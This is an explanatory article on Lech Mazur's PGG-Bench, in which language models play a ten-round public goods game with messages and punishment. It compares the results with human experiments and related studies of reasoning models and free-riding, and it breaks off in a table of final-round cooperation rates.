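# PGG-Bench: Lech Mazur's public goods game benchmark for language models

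## The public goods game and how PGG-Bench runs it

PGG-Bench, in full "Public Goods Game Benchmark: Contribute & Punish", has large language models play a public goods game against one another. In each game, five models decide how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund, and they can spend tokens to punish another player, who loses more than the punisher spends. Lech Mazur published the rules and results on GitHub in *PGG-Bench* (2025). He wanted to see whether the models would contribute their share, and whether punishment would deter those who did not or would set off cycles of revenge. The game is much older than language models, and most of what economists know about it comes from experiments with people.

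### The standard game

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as street lighting. Economic theory predicts that people will pay too little for such goods, because each person can benefit from what others pay. The public goods game is a laboratory version of this problem. Every player receives some tokens and chooses, without seeing the others' choices, how many to contribute to a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by some factor and divides it equally among all the players, including any who contributed nothing. Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while taking an equal share of the fund.

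Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give a formula for what a player earns in one round. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

earnings = y − g + a × G

Here y is the number of tokens the player receives, g is the player's own contribution, and G is the sum of everyone's contributions. The return per token, a, is the amount a player gets back from each token they contribute, and it equals the multiplier divided by the number of players. The game poses a dilemma when a is below 1, so a player loses on every token they contribute, but a times the number of players is above 1, so the group as a whole gains.

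Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens and set the return at 0.4, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Whatever the others do, a player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so keeping everything is what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

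Repeating the game ten times does not change the prediction if the players are selfish and rational, know this about one another, and know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the tenth round, because there is no later round in which the others could reward it. Contributing in the ninth round therefore won't change what anyone does in the tenth, so nobody has a reason to contribute then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

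People do not play this way at first. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions in the first rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of the players' tokens. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

### What punishment changed

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people could stop this decline if they could punish one another. They recruited 112 students at the University of Zurich in early 1996. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four, and received 20 new tokens every round. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round in the "stranger" sessions and kept them together in the "partner" sessions. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign punishment points to the others. Each point reduced the target's earnings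 for that round by 10 percent. Punishing a player cost from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten points.

A player who cares only about money should never punish, and so the new option should have made no difference. The mean contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
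| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The effect of punishment is clearest in the final round, where 82.5 percent of the partners contributed all 20 tokens when punishment was available and 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing when it wasn't. The order of play does not explain the gap, because some sessions began with punishment and others ended with it, and contributions jumped or fell as soon as the rule changed. Nor does the fact that players saw individual contributions only when they could punish, and otherwise saw just the group's total. In two extra sessions without punishment, reported in Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper, the experimenters showed every contribution, and the players contributed no more than before.

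Players aimed most of their punishment at those who had contributed less than the rest of the group. In the partner sessions, Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in which a player who had held tokens back was punished. In 89 percent of them, that player contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Establishing the threat required punishment that destroyed tokens on both sides, so groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. From the fourth round, partners earned more with it, and by the last round they were earning roughly 20 percent more.

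The students never learned who had punished them, and the screen shuffled the other players' contributions each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Punished players could therefore hardly take revenge on whoever had punished them, which is important for any comparison with PGG-Bench. Nikiforakis, an economist then at Royal Holloway, University of London, built on the same experiment but let punished players punish back. Contributions then declined steadily towards full free-riding, about as fast as they did without punishment.

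### Mazur's version and the models in it

Lech Mazur is chief executive of Advameg and founder of city-data.com, according to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He has also written a series of language-model benchmarks, including ones on word puzzles, creative writing, confabulation and several strategy games between models.

PGG-Bench appeared in the spring of 2025. It cannot be older than early March, when Alibaba released QwQ-32B, one of the models in it, and a public index of GitHub projects held a copy by 23 April. Mazur tested 18 models. Six of them are reasoning models, meaning language models that their developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering:

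- **Reasoning models:** o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking (Anthropic), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google), DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B (Alibaba).
- **Other models:** GPT-4.5 Preview and GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google), DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-Max (Alibaba), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), Mistral Large 2 and Grok 2 (xAI).

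Claude 3.7 Sonnet is in the list twice, once with extended reasoning and once without, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two modes. All 18 models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

### How a round works

Each of the five players starts with 20 tokens, and a game lasts ten rounds. Every round has four steps, which Mazur gives in this order:

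1. **Public messages.** The players write messages that all the others can read. They can use them to coordinate, persuade or threaten.
2. **Contribution.** Each player chooses how many tokens to pay into the fund, from none up to its whole current balance. Nobody sees the individual contributions until the round ends.
3. **Multiplication and division.** The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the five players receive equal shares. Any remainder carries over.
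4. **Punishment.** Each player may spend up to 10 tokens to punish exactly one other player, who loses three tokens for every token spent, up to a cap.

Each player carries its balance after the fourth step into the next round. After round ten, Mazur scores each player by its final balance relative to those of the other four. He combines the results across games into a TrueSkill rating, which estimates skill in multiplayer games. He also ran a version without the public messages, in which the models contributed less and punished more.

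The third step can leave a free-rider with more tokens than the players who contributed. If four players each contribute 10 of their 20 tokens in the first round and the fifth contributes nothing, the fund grows from 40 tokens to 64. If the game uses only whole tokens, each player receives 12 and the remaining 4 carry over. The contributors now have 22 tokens each (10 kept plus 12 received), and the free-rider has 32. Had the fifth player also contributed 10, the fund would have grown from 50 to 80, and everyone would have had 26. Free-riding therefore left the fifth player with 6 more tokens and each of the others with 4 fewer.

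The return per token here is 1.6 divided by 5, or 0.32, so a contributor gets back about a third of what it pays in. That is somewhat less than the 0.4 in Zurich, although the multiplier is the same. The other differences between the two designs go deeper:

| | Fehr and Gächter | PGG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 4 people | 5 language models |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Tokens | 20 new ones every round | 20 at the start, then the player's own balance |
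| Multiplier | 1.6 (computed) | 1.6 |
| Return per token | 0.4 | 0.32 (computed) |
| Communication | None | Public messages in the main version |
| Possible targets of punishment | Any or all of the others | One other player per round |

Carrying balances over from round to round probably changes the game most. In Zurich, a bad round cost a player only that round's earnings. In PGG-Bench, gains compound. If all five players contributed everything they had in every round and nobody punished, each would finish with about 2,200 tokens (20 × 1.6¹⁰, ignoring remainders). If nobody ever contributed or punished, each would finish with the original 20. Mazur reports average final balances between about 80 and 237 tokens, depending on the model, so the models created a good deal of wealth together, but far less than full cooperation would have produced. Losses compound too, because a player punished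 down to a few tokens has little left to contribute or punish with in later rounds.

Players in PGG-Bench also keep the labels P1 to P5 throughout a game, so they know whom they are dealing with. In the messages that Mazur quotes, they often name the player who punished them and say they will retaliate. In this respect the benchmark is closer to Nikiforakis's experiment than to the Zurich one, so we shouldn't expect punishment to work as well as it did in Zurich.

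### Size, upkeep and use

Mazur says the benchmark covers hundreds of matches but doesn't give a total. His results table lists the number of games each model played, from 113 for o1 to 148 for three others. These counts add up to 2,400 seats, which implies about 480 games at five seats per game. Roughly 130 games per model is a reasonable number to average over, though each model faced a random and changing set of opponents.

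Mazur does not seem to have extended the benchmark after its release. A copy of its README marked November 2025 lists the same 18 models, although the index that holds the copy may not have refreshed the text. He continued working on other tests. The tags on his *BAZAAR* benchmark, in which models trade in a simulated market, include o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

PGG-Bench would be hard for outsiders to check or repeat. Mazur links to a video replay of games and reprints many messages, but he links to no code, prompts or full game logs. The repository index srclog lists no programming language for the project, which fits a repository of text and images. The prompts are the most serious omission, because Mazur says they explicitly told the models to maximise their tokens relative to the others. Without the exact wording, nobody can tell how much of the models' behaviour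 followed from that instruction.

PGG-Bench has not been widely used. The srclog index lists a count of 36 for the project, apparently its number of GitHub stars, and no academic paper or news outlet is known to have used the results. Academic research on language models in public goods games has developed separately. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied costly punishment among language-model agents a few months after Mazur, and later work such as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites that paper. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) draws on the experiments with people, including Fehr and Gächter's, and adds managers and elections to the game.

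## Scoring by rank and what it rewards

Contributing is a worse choice in PGG-Bench than in the standard game because Mazur prompted the models to maximise their tokens relative to the others and his leaderboard depends only on the order of the five final balances.

### Why a contribution costs its owner ground

When a player contributes one token, every player receives 0.32 tokens from the fund. The contributor is 0.68 tokens poorer and each rival is 0.32 tokens richer, so the contributor loses one token relative to each rival.

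The multiplier has no effect on this result. Everyone receives the same share of the fund, so the gaps between players depend only on how many tokens each one kept. If the multiplier were 10, a contributor would get back two tokens for each one contributed but would still fall one token behind the rest. Scoring by rank also removes the players' common interest in the standard game. Five players tie whether they all contribute everything or all contribute nothing.

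Contributing can therefore improve a player's rank only through how the others respond. They may contribute more, and every token a rival contributes puts that rival one token further back. They may also refrain from punishing the player. In the earlier example, the free-rider had 32 tokens and the four contributors had 22 each. If one contributor now spends 4 tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 12 and drops to 20, behind the three contributors who didn't punish, but the punisher drops to 18 and is last.

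### What people do when money depends on rank

An economist had tried this incentive on people thirty years earlier. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, wanted to know whether people contribute out of kindness or because they have not understood the game. He recruited 120 students, who played ten rounds in groups of five and joined a new group every round. They received 60 new tokens each time, and the return per token was 0.5. Forty students played each of three versions:

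- **Regular:** students earned money in proportion to their tokens.
- **RegRank:** students earned money in the same way, but also saw how they ranked within their group.
- **Rank:** students earned money for their place alone, from 95 cents for the most tokens in a round down to 65 cents for the fewest.

The total prize money in the Rank version was fixed, so contributors could not all gain by cooperating. Andreoni reasoned that kindness would motivate few contributions under this rule, and he attributed those that people still made to confusion.

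| Version | Share of tokens contributed, round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds | Students contributing nothing in round 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular | 56.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 45% |
| RegRank | 45.8% | 9.0% | 22.8% | 65% |
| Rank | 32.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 92.5% |

Andreoni used the number of students who contributed anything to attribute about 43 percent of cooperation to kindness and 33 percent to confusion. The rest could have been either. A later experiment, *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, attributed about half of cooperation to confusion. It traced the whole decline in contributions to players becoming less confused, whereas Andreoni suspected that kind players had become frustrated.

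Andreoni's reasoning, under which every contribution would be a mistake, doesn't carry over directly to PGG-Bench, because he removed conditions that can make contributing worthwhile. His students could not talk or punish, and they did not stay with the same group. In PGG-Bench, a model that cares only about its rank may contribute to avoid punishment or to persuade others to contribute. It may have reason to contribute even in round ten, because the punishment step comes after the contributions.

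A contribution in PGG-Bench may thus reflect strategy, a failure to see the incentive, or a cooperative habit that outweighs the instruction. To separate these explanations, Mazur would need at least a second set of games whose prompt told each model to maximise its own tokens, as in Andreoni's Regular version. He reports a version without messages but none with a different goal. Even that comparison would be limited, because seeing their rank was enough to roughly halve the students' contributions, and the models evidently see one another's balances, which they quote in their messages.

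### Whether the opponent's name matters

Models may also play differently depending on who they think the other players are. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this in a 20-round public goods game without punishment. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In each round, each model received 10 points and could contribute any number of them, at a return of 0.8 per point. The prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent" in half of the games and falsely told each model that it was playing against itself in the other half. The prompts also told models to prioritise collective welfare, told them to prioritise their own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

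The first study ran 100 games for each combination of prompts. When both players had the collective instruction, all four models contributed less if told they were playing a copy of themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round on average. When both had the selfish instruction, all four contributed more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

These effects weakened or reversed when the setup changed. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of the opponent's name and no longer asked for their reasoning. Most differences shrank to less than one point, and with two selfish players the differences were positive for one pair of models and negative for the other. A third study put four real copies of one model in a game. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction then contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew about the copies, the opposite of the first study's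 result, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

Newer models also differ on this. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each a score for how similar its co-player was. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Six models always defected at a similarity of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and never at 100 percent. The similarity score produced much less cooperation in a public goods game with more than two players.

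The models in PGG-Bench seem to have known their opponents only as P1 to P5, and the results might have been different if they had seen model names. The results of Long and Teplica's second study were sensitive to wording, which also makes the missing PGG-Bench prompts a more serious gap.

### From finishing orders to ratings

Mazur calculates the ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it as a generalisation of Elo, the chess rating system, to games with any number of players.

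TrueSkill represents its estimate of a player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Mazur starts every model at μ = 10 and σ = 8.33, so the ratings begin equal and very uncertain. The usual starting mean is 25, but the lower figure changes nothing because only the differences between ratings matter.

TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around its skill, with a standard deviation of β, which Mazur sets at 4.17, and that players finish in order of performance. After each game, the system uses the finishing order to re-estimate each player's skill. With five players and no ties, the order amounts to four comparisons: first place beat second, second beat third, and so on. The algorithm adjusts all five estimates until they are consistent with these comparisons. Ratings change much more after an upset than after an expected result.

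The documentation of *TrueSkill*, a Python package that implements the system, gives an example with two new players. The winner's μ rises by 4.4 points, the loser's falls by the same amount, and σ drops from 8.33 to 7.17 for both. The next game starts from these new estimates.

Mazur sets the draw probability to 0.1, which means that two equally skilled players should tie in about one game in ten. The parameter τ allows skill to drift between games. Mazur sets it to 0, which is reasonable for models that do not learn from one game to the next.

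TrueSkill's ratings depend on the order of the games, even when skill is fixed, because it simplifies its estimate to a bell curve after every game and loses some information. In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) describe this as a weakness. They also note that a player who beats an opponent gets no further credit if that opponent later proves to be strong. They solve both problems by going through the same results repeatedly until the ratings settle. Mazur instead shuffles all the games 200 times, calculates the ratings from scratch each time and reports the median μ and σ, so no model gains or loses much from one particular order.

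### The leaderboard

Mazur's results are below, with a computed last column that ranks the models by average final balance.

| Rank | Model | μ | σ | Average tokens | Rank by tokens |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | o1 | 13.20 | 0.48 | 154.07 | 6 |
| 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 11.96 | 0.41 | 82.09 | 17 |
| 3 | o3-mini | 11.23 | 0.43 | 168.00 | 3 |
| 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 11.18 | 0.43 | 156.02 | 5 |
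| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 11.04 | 0.43 | 94.71 | 12 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 10.94 | 0.41 | 90.42 | 13 |
| 7 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 10.52 | 0.43 | 149.16 | 7 |
| 8 | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.45 | 0.43 | 126.95 | 8 |
| 9 | Grok 2 | 10.07 | 0.44 | 97.56 | 11 |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 10.05 | 0.44 | 99.40 | 9 |
| 11 | Qwen 2.5-Max | 9.73 | 0.41 | 82.62 | 16 |
| 12 | DeepSeek R1 | 9.68 | 0.47 | 79.70 | 18 |
| 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.49 | 0.44 | 236.76 | 1 |
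| 14 | QwQ-32B | 8.85 | 0.47 | 88.04 | 15 |
| 15 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.59 | 0.44 | 170.16 | 2 |
| 16 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.41 | 0.43 | 165.61 | 4 |
| 17 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8.37 | 0.42 | 98.64 | 10 |
| 18 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.19 | 0.46 | 88.77 | 14 |

A rating has no natural unit, but two ratings together give the chance that one model finishes above the other. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

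chance = Φ(Δμ / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

Δμ is the difference between the two means, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. By this formula, o1 finishes above Mistral Large 2 about 58 percent of the time, above Llama 3.1 405B, in 17th place, about 79 percent, and above Gemini 2.0 Flash about 91 percent. Apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash, even the weakest models on the list beat o1, the strongest, fairly often.

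Many of the models scored too close together to rank reliably. The uncertainty in the difference between two ratings is about 0.6 points, so gaps below 1.2 points don't mean much. The gap between o1 and Mistral Large 2 is 1.24, just above that limit. Third place and tenth place are 1.18 points apart, so the order of the eight models from o3-mini to GPT-4o is largely a matter of chance. The same is true of places 14 to 17, which lie within half a point of one another. Only the last place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which punished more than any other model, is beyond doubt. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which reports on a contest for language-model agents, similarly warns that Elo rankings are not always stable when agents differ little.

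### Winning without getting rich

Rating (μ) and average tokens are almost unrelated in this table, with a rank correlation of about 0.03 (computed). Claude 3.7 Sonnet has by far the highest average balance but ranks 13th by rating, while Mistral Large 2 ranks second with the second-lowest average.

This is partly because a few very rich games can dominate an average. If a model finishes nine games with 20 tokens and a tenth with 2,000, its average is 218, even though it usually finishes with 20. Mazur describes the outcomes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as highly variable and those of Mistral Large 2 as more consistent. TrueSkill ignores the size of a balance, so a game in which everyone ends with about 1,000 tokens counts no more than one in which everyone ends with about 20.

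A generous player also makes its rivals rich. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed more than any other model, and its partners had the highest average balances. If it finishes a game with 900 tokens and the other four players have 950 each, its average balance rises sharply, but it still comes last. With extended reasoning, the same model had an average balance about 80 tokens lower but a rating 1.7 points higher.

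Rank and reward also diverge in *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for social and strategic games between language-model agents. In one track, TrueSkill ratings fell within a narrow band while total rewards ranged from about −120 to +170. *MINDGAMES* concludes that TrueSkill alone can hide large differences in performance.

Mazur fairly describes the leaderboard as reflecting how well each model did what the prompts asked, so it would be wrong to read it as a ranking of cooperativeness. A high rating shows success at a competitive task. A low rating is harder to interpret, because a generous model may have misjudged the game or put the group's interest above its instructions.

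Measuring cooperation requires a different score. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) evaluates the outcomes of games by social welfare, or how well the players do as a group. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a free-riding index, which measures how far a player's contribution falls short of the group's average, and an efficiency gap, which compares the group's welfare with the best possible result. Final balances in PGG-Bench allow a similar comparison. The average across all seats is about 124 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes and about 2,200 under full cooperation, so the models achieved roughly 5 percent of the possible gain (computed). Because gains compound, this percentage makes the models look less cooperative than they were. Four rounds of full contribution would have been enough to reach that average.

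Mazur also concludes that the best models "strike a balance", punishing free-riders while sharing in the gains from cooperation. In the table, this description fits o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which are in the top four by rating and the top six by wealth. But Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro are also in the top six by rating, and they gained little from cooperation, with average balances below 100 tokens.

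The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that neither contributing the most nor contributing the least leads to a high rank. DeepSeek R1 contributed the least, and under rank scoring it would have finished near the top if the other models had not reacted. Instead it came 12th, one place above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed the most.

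## Messages and contributions

The models in Mazur's games finished with about 124 tokens on average, far below the maximum of about 2,199 under full cooperation. Because balances compound, growth per round is a fairer measure of the shortfall. If the players contribute a share s of their combined tokens and nobody punishes, the total grows by a factor of 1 + 0.6s that round. Going from 20 tokens to 124 in ten rounds takes growth of about 20 percent a round, a third of the 60 percent under full cooperation. A group that contributed a third of its tokens every round and never punished would finish with about the same average.

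### People in a game that compounds

*Growth and inequality in public good provision* (Gächter, Mengel and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar game played by people at Maastricht University. Groups of four stayed together for 10 or 15 rounds. As in PGG-Bench, each player started with 20 tokens and carried the balance from round to round. The multiplier was 1.5, so the return per token was 0.375. Some groups could also punish, at the same price as in PGG-Bench. There was no message stage, and players earned 5 cents for every token they had at the end, whatever their rank.

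The ten-round groups did as follows. The balances are group totals divided by four, and the growth rates are computed from the average balances.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of tokens contributed, round 1 | about 55% | about 60% |
| Share contributed, round 10 | about 35% | about 60% |
| Average final balance per player | 110 | 135 |
| Final balance per player, median group | 75 | 36 |
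| Final balance per player, richest group | 416 | 681 |
| Final balance per player, poorest group | 40 | 0 |
| Average growth per round | 19% | 21% |

Gächter and colleagues put a group's maximum at about 3,075 tokens, but that is the result of nine rounds of full contribution. Ten rounds give about 4,613 (computed). The groups without punishment therefore reached just under 10 percent of the maximum, not the 14 percent in the paper.

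The models that could send messages grew their tokens about as fast as people who could not, though with a slightly higher multiplier. Human groups with punishment had a higher average balance than those without it, but their median was less than half as high, because a few groups became very rich while others destroyed almost everything they had. Early inequality made this worse. Free-riders had more tokens left to spend on punishment, and in the more unequal groups they punished contributors more than contributors punished them.

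Selfish and fully rational players should still contribute nothing in this game, but Gächter and colleagues show that a small suspicion about the other players can change this. A selfish player may suspect that the others are conditional cooperators, who start by contributing 10 tokens and then match the lowest contribution of the previous round. In a ten-round game with fresh tokens each round, the player must think this about 20 percent likely before contributing makes sense. When earnings carry over, about 3 percent is enough, because early cooperation raises later earnings so much. This incentive is weaker in PGG-Bench, where the goal given in the prompt is a high rank.

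### What changed when the models could not talk

When the models could send messages, the share of tokens they contributed rose during the middle rounds and then dropped at the end, a pattern called the endgame effect. The human groups in Maastricht had no such drop in their ten-round games, but there was one in the last round of the 15-round games.

Without messages, the models contributed 37 percent of their tokens in the first round, and the share fell to 25 percent by the ninth, with no rise in between. Median final balances ranged from 4 to 12 tokens across models, less than the 20 tokens each model would have kept by doing nothing.

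Low contributions cannot explain this result. If the share fell evenly from 37 to 25 percent over nine rounds and then to zero, the average player would still finish with about 93 tokens without punishment (computed). Punishment was more than twice as heavy without messages, and in the typical such game it must have destroyed more than the fund created. Messages therefore seem to have helped the models both by raising contributions and by limiting the damage from punishment. Mazur does not separate the two effects or say how many games he ran without messages.

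Messages can help players cooperate even though nothing forces a player to keep its word. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A player who is willing to contribute if others do has to guess what they will do, and a promise is useful evidence about that. But promises won't change the choice of a player who always gains by keeping its tokens.

The messages that Mazur reprints suggest how this worked. Players often named an amount, such as 10 tokens each, and could check who had kept to it because everyone saw the contributions at the end of the round. GPT-4.5 Preview told the group that it had punished a player "for contributing less than promised". Players could also use messages to try to regain trust after a low contribution. DeepSeek R1 blamed a contribution of zero on a "technical error" and promised its full 101 tokens in the next round.

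The overall effect of messages was positive, but some discouraged cooperation. For example, o1 sometimes urged the others to contribute nothing and join it in punishing the leader.

### A controlled test of cheap talk

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested one-word messages using four models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their first game was a Stag Hunt, in which each of four players chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3.

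The four models never cooperated when they played together without messages. When each could first broadcast one word, they usually chose "stag", and cooperation rose to 96.7 percent. This is the easiest case for cheap talk, because a player who expects the other three to hunt the stag does best by keeping the promise and joining them.

A public goods game is harder because a player can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping the tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a version with four players, 20 new tokens per round and a punishment option that removed three tokens from a player for each token the punisher spent. The prompt told each model to maximise its own score.

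| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the multiplier that PGG-Bench uses, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by 31 percent. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to the exploitation and punishment of models that signalled an intention to cooperate. At a multiplier of 4, a player gets back one token for each one contributed, so the player loses nothing by contributing and there is no dilemma.

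The reported payoffs do not fit the stated rules. Ten rounds of full contribution at a multiplier of 4 should earn each player 800 tokens, but the reported figure is 480, which is what six rounds would earn. If the games with messages were shorter than the others, that could explain some or all of the lower payoff at a multiplier of 1.6. The rise in contributions does not depend on the number of rounds in the same way, and it agrees with Mazur's result. The evidence that messages increase contributions is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they affect payoffs.

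### Generous and stingy models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most generous model in PGG-Bench, kept its contributions high until the ninth round. With extended reasoning, it reduced its contributions over the last three rounds. DeepSeek R1, the least generous, contributed a smaller share as the game went on. Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always contributed something, and Mistral Large 2 kept its contributions steady.

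The models also tended to contribute round numbers of tokens, such as 5, 10, 15 or 20, or round shares, such as 50 or 75 percent. A fixed amount such as 10 tokens is easy to agree on and check, but it becomes a smaller share of a growing balance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected to this in several messages and demanded that richer players contribute in proportion to their wealth.

The models' messages differed on whether to contribute in the last round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning told the group that "contributing makes no sense" because it was the final round. GPT-4.5 Preview agreed with a similar proposal in one game but called for full cooperation in the final round of another. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each model took either view.

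Each token that a model contributes gives the other four players 1.28 tokens in total, which they can contribute again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's partners finished with the highest average balances and DeepSeek R1's with the lowest. Some of this difference comes directly from the two models' own contributions. The rest may come from imitation, if partners contributed more alongside a generous player and less alongside a stingy one, but the size of that effect cannot be determined from partners' balances alone.

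### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

The results for DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that reasoning makes models contribute less. Two other studies from 2025 tested this on many of the same models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6 and 20 new tokens per round. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these options. The agents could not talk, and their identities changed every round. The prompts, unlike Mazur's, did not give the models a goal. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

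| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort across its three settings, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from one run, while those for the other models come from five. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from other features of that company's training.

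*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes a closer comparison by pairing models from five developers. Each model was in a group of four and could either contribute all of its 100 points or keep them. Contributions were doubled, so each point contributed returned 0.5 points to each member. The models made one decision without knowing whether more rounds would follow. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

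| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 23 | DeepSeek R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Same model, extended thinking: 93 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B: 64 | Same model, extended thinking: 0 |

The reasoning version contributed less in all five pairs, though by very different amounts. The Claude and Qwen pairs best isolate the effect of reasoning because only the reasoning mode changes. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in a set number of steps before it answered. It contributed in 96 percent of trials without this instruction and in 33 percent with 15 steps. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning itself reduced contributions.

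They then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, close to the maximum of 4,000 (computed), while all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and everyone earned less. An o1 agent could thus earn more than its partners while making the group poorer, and PGG-Bench, where o1 has the highest rating, rewards that behavior.

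PGG-Bench's results match both studies on the direction of the effect, at least for the Claude and DeepSeek pairs. They add little evidence about the cause, because the prompt asked for a high rank. Contributions help a model's rivals, so a model that reasons well should cut them when the others have little time left to respond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with extended reasoning, and in one message it told the group that the goal was "relative standing, not absolute wealth". This could be a sign of selfishness or of following instructions more carefully.

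The setting can affect contributions as much as the model does. Llama 3.3 70B contributed nearly everything in the games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but in one PGG-Bench game it announced that it would contribute nothing, as it had throughout the game.

### Final rounds in newer models

More recent evidence points to large differences between developers and a much smaller effect of reasoning. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. Ten of his 38 games measure cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The prompts stated the number of rounds. Across the ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

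The round-by-round figures show a clear endgame effect in some models and almost none in others:

| Developer | Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
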